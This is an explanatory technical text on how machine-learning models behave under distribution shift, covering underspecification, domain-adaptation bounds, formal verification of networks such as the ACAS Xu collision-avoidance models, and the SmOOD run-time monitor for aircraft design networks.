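Training starts from random parameter values and usually takes the examples in a random order. A computer generates these choices from a number called the random seed. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, changing only the seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on another collection of images. They tested the copies on strongly distorted versions of ImageNet's test pictures and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in varied settings and positions. The table gives the average accuracy,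 with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

| Test pictures | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The copies of ResNet-50 had almost the same accuracy on the standard pictures, but their accuracy varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated pictures. A copy two standard deviations above the average would classify about 24.5% of the pixelated pictures correctly, while a copy two standard deviations below it would classify about 15% correctly.

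D'Amour and colleagues found no clear correlation between a network's standard score and its accuracy on the distorted pictures, so a developer could not have used the score to pick the copies that handled distortion better. Accuracy on one distortion did not clearly predict accuracy on another either, so a developer who tests for pixelation may learn little about contrast. However, the team tested groups of only 50 and 30 networks and could easily have missed a weak correlation.

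A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many networks that do about equally well on held-out data. These networks may or may not behave alike on other data. Accuracy fell from 76% to 20% on pixelated pictures for copies of ResNet-50 trained from different seeds. Most of that drop was common to all the copies, and underspecification accounts only for the differences between them. On ObjectNet, the copies had similar accuracy. The seed therefore matters a lot in some conditions and little in others, and the held-out score is not enough to tell which.

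The team found similar differences in medical networks. They trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. For two of the copies, they compared the predicted probabilities of disease with how often patients had it. The results for the two copies were nearly identical on each of the four camera types in the training data, but clearly different on a fifth type absent from that data.

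They also built 1,000 simple models that predict eye pressure from genes. Many genetic variants almost always occur together in groups, so the choice of variant within a group hardly affects a model's accuracy in the training population. Each model used a different selection of variants. The models' accuracy on British people only weakly predicted their accuracy on non-British people, with a rank correlation of 0.135.

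Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) later saw the same effect in networks that detect tumours in tissue images (*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*). Ten networks with different random seeds had similar accuracy on tissue from familiar hospitals, but their accuracy varied on tissue from a new one.

A textbook epidemic model that D'Amour and colleagues use as an example makes the cause easier to see. It has two parameters, the transmission rate $\beta$ and the number of days $D$ for which a patient stays infectious. In the early weeks nearly everyone is still susceptible, and the number of infections grows at the rate $\beta-1/D$. Early case counts therefore reveal this difference but not the two separate values. To take invented numbers, $\beta$ = 0.2 with $D$ = 10 gives growth of 0.1 per day, and so does $\beta$ = 0.6 with $D$ = 2. Both versions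 fit the early weeks equally well. But the share of the population infected at the peak is

$$1-\frac{1+\ln(\beta D)}{\beta D}$$

This is 15.3% if patients stay infectious for ten days and 1.5% if for two. Rule-based tests would not distinguish the two versions, because both keep the total population constant and predict more infections when transmission is faster.

Differences like these arise by accident. Work in cryptography shows that someone who controls the training can also deliberately plant unwanted behaviour that black-box tests, which examine only inputs and outputs, can miss.

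### A bound on production error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out how much a classifier's error can grow when its inputs change. Their bound is for classifiers that choose between two answers. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of classifiers that training could return, such as all possible settings of one network's parameters. For every classifier $h$ in that set,

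$$\varepsilon_{\text{prod}}(h)\;\le\;\varepsilon_{\text{train}}(h)+\tfrac12\,d+\lambda$$

The training-domain error, $\varepsilon_{\text{train}}(h)$, is the share of inputs from the training distribution that $h$ gets wrong. A held-out test estimates it.

The distance $d$ measures how different the two distributions are, using pairs of classifiers from $\mathcal{H}$. Each pair disagrees on some fraction of training inputs and some fraction of production inputs, and $\tfrac12 d$ is the largest gap between those two fractions over all pairs.

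The joint error $\lambda$ is the lowest sum of training-domain error and production error that any single classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ can achieve.

To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the best joint classifier. In production, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement in production is at most their rate on training inputs plus $\tfrac12 d$. On training inputs, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. The production error of $h$ is therefore at most its training-domain error plus $\tfrac12 d$ plus $\lambda$, the sum of $h^*$'s errors in the two domains.

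For example, suppose a classifier is wrong on 2% of training inputs, and the largest gap between disagreement rates on training and production inputs is 10 percentage points. Suppose also that the best joint classifier is wrong on 1% of training inputs and 2% of production inputs, so $\lambda$ is 1 + 2 = 3%. The first classifier's production error is then at most 2 + 10 + 3 = 15%.

An engineer can estimate the distance without production labels by training another classifier to tell training inputs from production inputs. The better it separates them, the larger the distance. But Ben-David and colleagues note that finding the best such classifier is computationally intractable, even among linear classifiers. The approximation they use can only underestimate the distance, so a bound calculated from it may not hold.

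Estimating the distance from a finite sample also adds a term to the bound, and this term can be very large. The experiment published with the bound used linear classifiers with 1,600 features to judge whether product reviews were positive. With 5,000 unlabelled reviews from each type of product and 95% confidence, the extra term is about 9.7, although an error rate can never exceed 1. Even without that term, the distance alone was well above ½ when the classifiers were trained on reviews of books or DVDs and tested on reviews of clothing, so the bound allowed more errors than guessing would produce. The distance was still useful for comparison, because training on more distant products led to more errors.

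### The part that depends on production labels

The joint error $\lambda$ includes production error, so it depends on the correct labels for production data. Suppose a spam filter misclassifies 2% of the mail of the users whose messages trained it. A new user receives the same mix of messages, so the distance is zero. Newsletters make up 30% of the mail, and the original users wanted them.

If the new user wants newsletters too, the filter's error stays at 2%. If she considers them spam, the error rises to between 28% and 32%. Any filter must then be wrong about each newsletter for either the original users or the new one, so $\lambda$ is at least 30%. The messages are identical in both cases, so analysing unlabelled mail cannot show which case applies, and somebody has to ask the new user.

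Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that anyone with enough labelled production data to estimate $\lambda$ accurately would have little reason to rely on the training domain. In their review experiment, they treated $\lambda$ as negligible because a classifier that gives weight to positive and negative words should work for every product. This was a reasonable judgement about language, but it did not come from the test results.

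*KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) notes that $\lambda$ is zero if the right answer to each input is the same in both domains and $\mathcal{H}$ contains a classifier that always gives it. Some training methods instead try to reduce the distance by making the network represent the two sets of inputs similarly. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) points out that this may not be enough when no classifier does well on both domains.

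*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) studies learning methods that receive labelled training data and unlabelled production inputs. It shows that no such method can guarantee success unless the two sets of inputs are similar and at least one of the classifiers being considered does well on both. A better proof could not remove these requirements, which hold even if the right answer to each input never changes. The paper also describes pairs of tasks for which the available data look the same, yet reweighting the training examples to match production greatly improves the result in one task and badly damages it in the other.

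More data helps only up to a point. Ben-David and Urner's *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* makes very strong assumptions, including that a small set of classifiers contains one that makes no errors on production data. Even then, the number of samples required grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, although most of the samples can be unlabelled. These results concern classifiers that cannot abstain from answering.

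### Estimating accuracy without labels

An operator may want only to know how accurate one trained network is on a set of unlabelled production inputs. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that even this is impossible to determine in general. Even if she knows the training distribution and the distribution of production inputs perfectly, she can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy only if her assumptions about the shift leave exactly one possible relation between production inputs and their labels.

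An invented example shows how much the assumption matters. A network reports a disease whenever a scan shows a shadow. At the clinic where developers tested it, 10% of patients are ill. A shadow appears on 80% of scans from ill patients and 10% of scans from healthy ones, so the network misdiagnoses 11% of patients. At a new hospital, 45% of scans show a shadow, and nobody has diagnosed the patients yet.

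| Assumption | What stays the same | Patients who are ill | Network's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift | How often ill and healthy patients have a shadow | 50% | 15% |
| Covariate shift | How likely a patient with a given scan is to be ill | 22.5% | 25% |

Label shift is the right assumption if the hospital simply receives more ill patients, and covariate shift is right if doctors send patients there because of a shadow on the scan. The unlabelled scans look the same in both cases. Without either assumption, the error could be anything from zero, if the patients with shadows are exactly the ill ones, to 100%, if they are exactly the healthy ones. Garg and colleagues give a similar example with bell curves, in which any method that is correct under one of these shifts must be wrong under the other.

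One practical method nevertheless predicts accuracy on production data from the network's confidence. Suppose the network classifies 90% of labelled validation images correctly, and its confidence is above 0.7 on 90% of all the validation images. The method then uses 0.7 as its threshold, because the share of images above it matches the accuracy. If only 60% of production images exceed that threshold, the method predicts an accuracy of 60% in production.

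On most of the benchmarks, which included corrupted photographs and satellite images, the prediction was off by 0.4 to 5.8 percentage points on average. It was less accurate when the production images showed kinds of object missing from the training data, such as new types within a familiar class. On the four datasets of this sort, one version of the method was off by about 7 to 18 points, though it still did better than the earlier methods in the comparison. An operator can reasonably use such an estimate as a warning sign, but in the spam example the method would predict 98% accuracy whether or not the new user considered newsletters spam.

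### When familiar and shifted accuracy rise together

Impossibility results describe what could happen, but real shifts may be much milder. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical classifiers to modern networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on shifted data. With both axes rescaled, the points often lay almost exactly on a straight line. The line accounted for 99.7% of the variation among 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on a newly collected version of it, and 98.4% among 162 models tested on satellite images from later years. Changing the network design, training time or amount of training data mostly moved a model along the line.

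If this were universal, a developer could improve performance on unfamiliar data just by improving the held-out score. But the line was usually below equality, so models still lost accuracy on shifted data. Miller and colleagues reproduce the pattern in a simple mathematical model. Each of two classes forms a bell-shaped cloud of points in many dimensions, and the shift moves the centres of the clouds and changes their spread. The accuracies of a linear classifier then satisfy, approximately,

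$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}})=a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{familiar}})$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the slope $a$ depends only on the shift. With $a$ = 0.7, a classifier that is right on 95% of familiar data is right on about 87.5% of shifted data, and one that is right on 99% drops to about 94.8%. The second classifier is still more accurate, but it makes about five times as many errors on shifted data as on familiar data.

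To turn a held-out score into a forecast, an engineer therefore needs to know the slope, and normally has to estimate it from labelled examples from the shifted conditions. The model also applies only when the direction of the shift is unrelated to the particular classifier. If an adversary chooses the shift to exploit a classifier's weaknesses, the relation can fail.

Miller and colleagues found exceptions in real data too. The most serious was Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue image patches that models classify by whether they contain tumour. Models with 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals had anywhere from about 50% (no better than guessing) to 95% accuracy at a new one. The team attributes most of the shift between hospitals to differences in how they stain and photograph tissue.

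Models that are more accurate on familiar data can even be less accurate on other data. Wenzel and colleagues, in *Assaying Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (2022), had found no such trade-off in a large comparison. Teney and colleagues re-examined the tissue images. They took ten networks trained with different random seeds and retrained the last layer of each with ten more seeds, for one to ten passes through the data, producing 1,000 models. In nearly all of the ten groups, models trained for longer were slightly more accurate on images from familiar hospitals and less accurate on images from the new one. The pattern was clearer in another 24,000 models trained to rely on different features of the images.

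The inverse relation disappeared when the researchers plotted only the models trained for ten passes and pooled all ten groups. They argue that earlier studies missed it by also comparing too narrow a selection of models. They found inverse relations, to varying extents, in four of five other datasets.

A neural network can test well by relying on a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar data. Suppose that in ColoredMNIST, a dataset of coloured handwritten digits, colour indicates the right label in 90% of training images but only 10% of production images. A classifier that uses only colour will score 90% on held-out images with the same colour pattern as the training set, but 10% in production. If another classifier uses shape and scores 75% on both, a developer who selects by held-out score will still choose the one that uses colour.

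*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that standard methods were highly accurate in domains where colour had its usual relation to the label but did poorly where that relation was reversed. The gap became much smaller when the training data included another domain with the reversed relation. This remedy requires labelled data in which the misleading feature no longer has its usual relation to the label, which more images from the original domains would not provide.

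Teney and colleagues say it is difficult to estimate how common inverse relations are. The evidence still supports choosing the more accurate of two networks when the shift is mild, as it was in the new version of CIFAR-10. However, a developer has to know that the shift is mild, and cannot learn this from the held-out score.

Examining a network's internal processing has not yet solved the problem either. In *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Khaitan and Banerjee (2026) say that finding a principled way to analyse robustness to shift is an open problem. They measure how differently a network processes images of different classes. In one network, this separation fell from 0.365 on ordinary photographs to 0.064 on artistic versions of the same kinds of object. A developer can use such a drop to detect a shift, but cannot read the network's accuracy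 from it.

### Assumptions that permit extrapolation

Knowledge of the application can support conclusions about unfamiliar inputs that test results alone cannot, provided it also holds under the unfamiliar conditions. Ben Braiek and Khomh define robustness only relative to a stated range of changes and a tolerated loss of performance. Within that range, an engineer can sometimes derive a limit on the error.

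One useful piece of knowledge is how fast the true quantity can change. Suppose engineers measure a wing temperature of 40 °C in outside air at 10 °C. They know from physics that each extra degree in the air changes the wing temperature by at most $L$ = 1.2 °C if all other conditions stay the same. If $f(x)$ is the true wing temperature in air at $x$ degrees, the network's error satisfies

$$|N(x)-f(x)|\;\le\;|N(x)-40|+L\,|x-10|$$

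In air at 14 °C, the true temperature must lie between 35.2 °C and 44.8 °C, so a prediction of 43 °C is wrong by at most 7.8 °C. The engineers also know that warmer air cannot cool the wing, which raises the lower limit to 40 °C and reduces the largest possible error to 3 °C. The sensitivity rule could not limit the error without the limit on the rate. That limit also rules out $N_2$, the network from the start of this section, because its predictions rise by more than 1.2 °C per degree in air at 40 °C.

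The guarantee weakens as inputs move further from the measured flights. In air at 40 °C, the temperature being predicted could be anything from 40 °C to 76 °C, so even a prediction of 58 °C, the midpoint, could be wrong by 18 °C. The range widens when several inputs differ from the measured ones, because the possible change from each adds to the total. Keeping every possible flight close to a measured one would require measuring far more flights than the wing model's 90.

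The value of $L$ must also come from a source other than the familiar data. In the climb-time example, an engineer who took the limit from the recorded flights would have missed the steeper rise at higher weights and derived a false guarantee.

Knowing what caused a shift can be just as useful. If the hospital in the screening example knows that doctors refer patients because of a shadow on the scan, it can use the 25% estimate and discard the 15% one. This works because the clinic's data contain scans with and without shadows. If the hospital's scans showed something absent from the clinic's data, knowing the reason for referral would not be enough.

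An engineer who knows the form of the true relation can extrapolate further. D'Amour and colleagues note that epidemiologists constrain their models with outside data, such as clinical evidence on how long patients carry a virus. Suppose doctors find that patients stay infectious for 8 to 12 days, and early cases grow at a rate of 0.1 per day. The product $\beta D$ must then lie between 1.8 and 2.2, which puts the peak between 11.8% and 18.7% of the population and rules out the forecast of 1.5%. The range holds for a peak nobody has observed yet, as long as the model is right and people do not change their behaviour when they hear the forecast.

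## Proving properties over whole regions of input

A tester runs a network on one input at a time. Because a trained network is a fixed formula, a program called a verifier can analyse it and sometimes prove a statement about every input in a region, including inputs far from any test or training example. The verifier takes the network $N$, an input region $R$ and a property that the output should have, then searches for an $x$ in $R$ for which $N(x)$ lacks the property.

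If the verifier finds an input that violates the property, it returns that input as a counterexample. If it shows that no such input exists, it has proved the property for the whole region, whereas a search that finds no violation may have missed one. The verifier can also run out of time, which leaves the question open.

A proof also holds regardless of how often each input occurs. If the region contains every input from both the mild city and the mountain winter, the proof applies equally in both places, unlike a failure rate measured in the city.

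### Why a true property can be hard to prove

Suppose a small network receives a car's sideways position $x$, in metres from the centre of its lane, with positions to the left counted as negative. The network should output the car's distance from the centre. It has two hidden units:

$$h_1=\max(0,x),\qquad h_2=\max(0,-x),\qquad y=h_1+h_2$$

A ReLU is a unit that keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with 0, and it is the most common kind in verification work. This network is exactly right, because $y$ always equals the absolute value of $x$. The car stays within 1 metre of the centre, and an engineer wants to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5.

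The simplest method, interval bounds, computes the lowest and highest value of each unit in turn. Since $x$ lies between −1 and 1, $h_1$ and $h_2$ each lie between 0 and 1, so their sum lies between 0 and 2. The upper bound is above 1.5, so the method fails to prove the property, although the true maximum is 1. The bound is loose because the calculation allows both hidden units to equal 1, which would require the car to be a metre to the left and a metre to the right at the same time.

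One remedy is to split the region. If $x$ is between 0 and 1, $h_2$ is 0 and $y$ is at most 1. If $x$ is between −1 and 0, $h_1$ is 0 and $y$ is again at most 1. Together, these two bounds prove the property.

Another remedy is to bound each unit by a straight line instead of a number:

$$h_1\le\frac{1+x}{2},\qquad h_2\le\frac{1-x}{2},\qquad\text{so}\quad y\le 1$$

The $x$ terms cancel, so the proof needs no splitting. In larger networks, linear bounds are also loose, so the best verifiers combine them with splitting.

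Splitting can take a lot of computation. Each ReLU is either active (it passes its value on) or inactive (it outputs 0), so a network with 300 of them has up to $2^{300}$ combinations, or about $10^{90}$. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A fast method for all such networks would give a fast method for every problem in the class NP, and nobody has found one or proved that none exists.

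*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes a benchmark that turns logic puzzles called 3-SAT into networks. Each input stands for a variable that should be 0 (false) or 1 (true). One output reaches 1 only if the variables satisfy every clause of the puzzle, and another is positive if any input is not exactly 0 or 1. Verifying the network therefore means solving the puzzle. Four verifiers solved all 100 puzzles, which had up to 100 variables. NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, so an engineer cannot use it to predict how long her own network will take to verify.

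### The aircraft collision-avoidance networks

ACAS Xu is a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. An early design stored its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, a lot for certified aircraft hardware. Its developers explored replacing the table with 45 small networks totaling less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs and takes five numbers as input: the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both. It scores five options, which are a weak or strong turn to either side and "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is needed.

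Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient to prove the absence of faulty advice, because the inputs are continuous. Their verifier, Reluplex, temporarily allows a ReLU's input and output to be inconsistent and tries to repair them. It splits a unit into its active and inactive cases only after five repairs. Splitting about a tenth of the units was often enough to determine the state of all the others.

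The Reluplex paper checks ten properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks. One states that if the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed threshold (lower scores are better). The Reluplex solver proved this for 41 networks in about 110 hours and timed out on the other four. It also proved that 42 networks never advise "clear of conflict" in certain situations with the other aircraft directly ahead. It could not determine whether one network ever advises a strong turn when the vertical separation is large.

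In the 2026 competition, three verifiers each settled all 186 combinations of network and property, with a limit of 116 seconds per combination. They proved that the property held in 139 and found counterexamples in the other 47. Faster hardware accounts for some of the improvement, but the methods have also become much better.

A counterexample does not necessarily mean that the network is at fault. Katz and colleagues found that 35 networks violated a property requiring that "clear of conflict" never be the worst option when the other aircraft is distant and slow. They later judged this acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. A proof also does not guarantee good advice, since a network that always advised a strong left turn would satisfy the property about an aircraft directly ahead.

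### Current scale

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams and 25 benchmarks. The competition grew to 13 tools and 30 benchmarks in 2026. That year's winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, 1,982 with proofs and 1,182 with counterexamples. The table gives its results on some of these problems.

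| Network's task | What may vary | Parameters | Proved | Violated | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | Ranges of five flight measurements | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Recognising objects indoors | Tiny camera movements | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Classifying photographs (TinyImageNet) | Small changes to pixels | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Classifying photographs (vision transformers) | Each pixel value, by 1/255 of its range | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
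| Classifying photographs (VGGNet-16) | From one pixel to all of them | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

How hard a network is to verify depends on more than its size. The winning tool proved every property of VGGNet-16 but couldn't settle more than a third of the problems for transformers about 2,000 times smaller. The transformer problems were hard partly because their designers had removed the ones a simple method could prove. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. No other tool produced a counterexample, but the correct answers are unknown, and ACT received ten penalties on other benchmarks.

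Verifiers can have bugs. The organisers recorded incorrect results or missing counterexamples for eight of the tools, including one for the winner. The runner-up, Vibecheck, received no penalties, although its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, while a computer rounds numbers when it runs the network. If an output is extremely close to the boundary between right and wrong, the result can depend on the software that runs the network. Ladner and colleagues would eventually like every verifier to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

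### Regions that nobody can write down

The collision-avoidance networks suit verification because an engineer can write "directly ahead" as a range of angles and distances, including conditions that are missing from the training data. There is no such formula for "all pedestrians in fog", because the engineer would have to define which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian.

Researchers who verify image networks therefore usually start from a labelled photograph and allow each pixel value to change by a small amount. The competition report gives results for networks trained to make such proofs easier. One of them classified 83.5% of the CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly. For 66.0% of the photographs, α,β-CROWN proved that the network's answer stays correct if every pixel value moves by up to 2 steps on the 255-step scale. It ran out of time on another 6.6%. A network trained for changes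 of up to 8 steps classified only 57.2% of the photographs correctly, and proofs succeeded for 35.5%.

Even 8 steps is far too few to turn a clear road sign into a snowy one, and making the region much larger does not help. If every pixel may change by up to 128 steps, the region around any photograph includes the same plain grey picture. The regions around a 40 sign and a 60 sign would then both contain that picture, and no network can label it both 40 and 60, so the property must fail for at least one of the signs.

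The camera movements in the table are a more natural kind of change, but they are tiny, such as a shift of 0.01 millimetres, and a robot's camera will move further than that almost immediately. Each proof also starts from a collected and labelled photograph, so proving a property around 10,000 photographs doesn't show that it holds for a scene unlike any of them.

A region can also contain points that don't correspond to any real input. One benchmark checks networks that classify sentences, including requests for medical advice. Another model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and each region is the smallest box that contains the numbers for a set of rewordings of one sentence. The winning verifier proved 418 of these properties and found counterexamples to 662. But a counterexample can be any point in the box, and there may be no sentence that produces those 30 numbers.

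### Proofs over a generative model

Toledo, Shriver and colleagues, in *Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs*, replace the missing formula with a generative model, like those that testers use to filter their inputs. They train a variational autoencoder and keep its decoder $M$, which turns a short list of numbers $z$ into an image. They connect the decoder to the front of the network and ask the verifier to prove that

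$$N(M(z))\ \text{has the property for every}\ z\in[-c,c]^d$$

Here $d$ is the length of the list, and $c$ sets how far each number may be from 0. The verifier now checks only images that the decoder can generate, instead of every arrangement of pixels.

They tried this on a small network that classifies pictures of clothing, with 20 properties. One property states that if the network's top choice is "sneaker", it must rank "sandal" above "shirt". The verifiers proved none of the properties when the input could be any combination of pixel values, and their counterexamples had little recognisable pattern. With the decoder attached, one verifier completed a proof in 25 of its 100 runs, five per property. Most of the counterexamples now looked at least somewhat like clothing, so a developer could learn more from them.

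However, the proofs cover only pictures the decoder can generate. Its designers had to keep it very small, with two numbers in $z$ and 24 hidden units, so that the verifiers could handle it. They set $c$ = 3, which covers about 99.5% of the decoder's output if the two numbers follow independent standard normal distributions, as the method intends. That percentage does not measure how many real pictures the decoder can reproduce. Each clothing picture in this collection has 784 pixels, and varying two numbers can produce only a two-dimensional surface in that 784-dimensional space. A real picture will almost never lie exactly on the surface, and the proof does not extend to pictures even slightly off it. Toledo and colleagues say that further studies must guarantee that the generative model is faithful to the real inputs.

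Verifiers can now handle much larger generators. In one competition benchmark, a generator takes a vehicle's distance and other inputs and draws the view from a car's camera, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The combined networks have up to 68 million parameters. The winning verifier settled 20 of 21 problems, proving 8 and finding counterexamples for 12. A larger generator can draw more varied pictures, but it can also draw the vehicle in the wrong place, so a mismatch between the estimated and requested distances may come from an error in either network.

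*VeriFlow* (2024) uses a different kind of generator, a flow model, which also gives the probability density of each input. An engineer can then limit a proof to inputs with high density and choose how much probability the region should contain. But that probability comes from the model, which may assign almost none to conditions missing from its training pictures, such as fog.

In some applications, an engineer can specify the input region but not the correct outputs. *Verifying Generalization in Deep Learning* (2023) uses a verifier to measure how far independently trained networks can disagree within a specified region, and ranks networks higher when they agree with the others. In three settings, this ranking identified decision-making networks that generalised well to out-of-distribution inputs. A developer can use it to discard unreliable networks, even when the candidates differ only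 in their random seed. But networks trained on the same data can share a mistake, so agreement throughout the region does not prove that any of them is right.

### From the network to the whole system

Whether two aircraft stay apart also depends on how they respond to a network's advice and whether the sensors measured the distance correctly, so proving that the advice is suitable does not prove that they will stay apart. Some competition problems include the motion of the controlled system in the network, so that a verifier can check whether the system stays within its safety limits. The winner settled all 12 problems in one such benchmark, but these are small control tasks with two to six state variables. The proofs also depend on accurate equations of motion.

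Bensalem and colleagues propose a two-step method for larger systems. Engineers first analyse and test the whole system to find which of the network's errors could cause harm. Some errors might be harmless, such as when a car's perception network mislabels an object without changing what the car does. Engineers then analyse the network itself and try to show that the harmful errors are rare enough.

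The two steps have to account for errors that occur together. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss 1% of pedestrians. If their misses are independent, both miss the same pedestrian one time in 10,000. If the same conditions cause all the misses, both miss the same pedestrian one time in 100. Bensalem and colleagues therefore use an overall error rate for the network only if its failures are unrelated to those of other components. Otherwise, they want a statement about the error on each input.

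They have two reasons, besides the unpredictable environment, for not expecting a deterministic guarantee from either step. First, a proof needs a region and a property, and people use machine learning largely for tasks they cannot specify this way. Second, they doubted that verifiers could handle modern networks. The VGGNet-16 results weaken the second objection, but a faster verifier would not supply a missing description of the environment.

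Bensalem and colleagues instead propose a statistical guarantee for a network combined with a run-time monitor. The monitor groups the network's recorded behaviour into boxes, some containing good decisions and others bad ones. It accepts a new decision if the network's behaviour falls in a good box and rejects it if it falls in a bad one. Engineers would estimate the error rate within each box and the probability that a future input falls in any of them. Bensalem and colleagues leave the formula for combining these estimates to future work. Both estimates also assume that new inputs come from the same distribution as the recorded ones.

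## Detecting unfamiliar inputs in production

A network that makes mistakes on some inputs can still be useful if another component, a run-time monitor, catches those inputs first. The monitor has to rely on the input itself or on how the network responds to it, because in production the right answer isn't yet known and so can't be compared with the network's output.

Ben Braiek built a monitor called SmOOD because his domain-aware tests could find faults in aircraft neural networks but could not show that none remained. Aircraft engineers compare thousands of possible designs on a computer before building anything. Their detailed simulation took almost three hours to assess 1,960 designs. A neural network took less than 16 milliseconds, but some of its predictions were badly wrong. SmOOD tries to identify the designs that the network would get badly wrong and send them to the simulation,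 so that engineers can use the network's fast predictions for the rest.

### How SmOOD examines a design

*SmOOD* (Ben Braiek, Tfaily and colleagues, 2022) relies on the simulated physics being mostly smooth, which means that a small change to a design normally changes its performance only slightly. If the network's output varies sharply around a design, the network is probably unreliable there.

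Each design $x$ consists of 15 numbers, such as the proportions of the wing and the thrust of the engines. SmOOD makes many small random changes $\Delta$ to these numbers and runs the network on each altered design. It also computes the derivatives $J$, which give the rate at which the output changes with each input. The results form a profile of four numbers:

$$\mathbb{E}\,|N(x+\Delta)-N(x)|,\quad \text{Var}\,|N(x+\Delta)-N(x)|,\quad \lVert\mathbb{E}\,J(x+\Delta)\rVert,\quad \lVert\text{Var}\,J(x+\Delta)\rVert$$

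The first two are the average and the variance of the change in the output. The other two measure the size of the average derivatives and how much the derivatives vary.

Suppose a network predicts climb time from weight alone, and SmOOD changes the weight by up to 1 tonne either way. Around one design, the prediction rises steadily by 0.5 minutes per tonne. Around another, the slope jumps from 0.5 to 4 minutes per tonne exactly at the design's weight.

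| Part of the profile | Steady slope | Sudden bend |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in output | 0.25 | 1.13 |
| Variance of that change | 0.02 | 1.44 |
| Average slope | 0.5 | 2.25 |
| Variance of the slope | 0 | 3.06 |

A second model, the classifier, combines many small decision trees and learns which profiles are suspicious. To train it, the team labelled a validation design OOD if the network's error against the known simulation result exceeded a margin derived from a 99% confidence interval for the validation error. Only 1.4% to 5% of the validation designs received this label, depending on the quantity, so the team added synthetic OOD profiles before training. In use, the classifier gives each new design a risk score between 0 and 1, and designs that score above 0.5 go to the simulation.

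### Three aircraft case studies

The team tested SmOOD on networks that predict an aircraft's maximum takeoff weight, the time it needs to climb to cruising altitude, and the length of runway it needs to take off safely or stop if an engine fails. Recall is the share of OOD designs that SmOOD flagged, and precision is the share of flagged designs that were OOD.

| Quantity | OOD designs | Recall | Precision | Reduction in error | Speed-up over simulating everything |
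|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take-off weight | 1.17% | 91% | 72% | 47% | 68 times |
| Climb time | 5.26% | 93% | 70% | 45% | 14 times |
| Runway length | 1.12% | 73% | 76% | 12% | 94 times |

Ben Braiek reports a speed-up of 14.2 for runway length, but this must be a misprint. The run times in the same table are just under two minutes and almost three hours, which implies a speed-up of about 94. The average speed-up of 58 for the three networks is correct only if the runway length figure is close to that.

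For climb time, about 103 of the 1,960 test designs were OOD. SmOOD flagged about 96 of them and missed 7. It also flagged about 41 designs that were not OOD, so the simulation had to run on about 137 designs. At 5.4 seconds each, those runs take a little over 12 minutes, which is nearly the whole run time of the combined system. The false alarms account for almost 4 of those minutes.

The team measured error as a root mean square, so the 45% reduction is a 70% reduction in mean squared error. The 7% of designs that SmOOD flagged had therefore caused about 70% of the squared error. For runway length, the same calculation gives only 23%.

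The recall figures for take-off weight and runway length are based on only about 23 and 22 OOD designs, respectively. If SmOOD caught 16 of 22, the 95% confidence interval for its recall is about 50% to 89%, so the gap between 73% and 91% could be partly due to chance.

Even seven missed designs out of 1,960 could matter. The Bombardier engineers pointed out that an automated search uses these predictions and reports a single best design, so an inefficient choice could stay hidden for quite a while. Because the search selects for good predicted performance, it is more likely than a random draw to choose a missed design whose climb time the network badly underestimates.

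Ben Braiek and colleagues compared SmOOD with an older method, a Gaussian process, which is a statistical model that predicts a value and estimates the prediction's uncertainty. The older method flagged a design if the prediction differed too unevenly from the known results for similar designs. It caught only 2% to 10% of its OOD designs. The Gaussian process's uncertainty estimates did not help either, because they were typically slightly lower on OOD designs than on the others. But the two methods had different OOD designs to detect. For climb time, 41% of the test designs counted as OOD for the Gaussian process, compared with only 5% of the same designs for the network.

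### What SmOOD's recall measures

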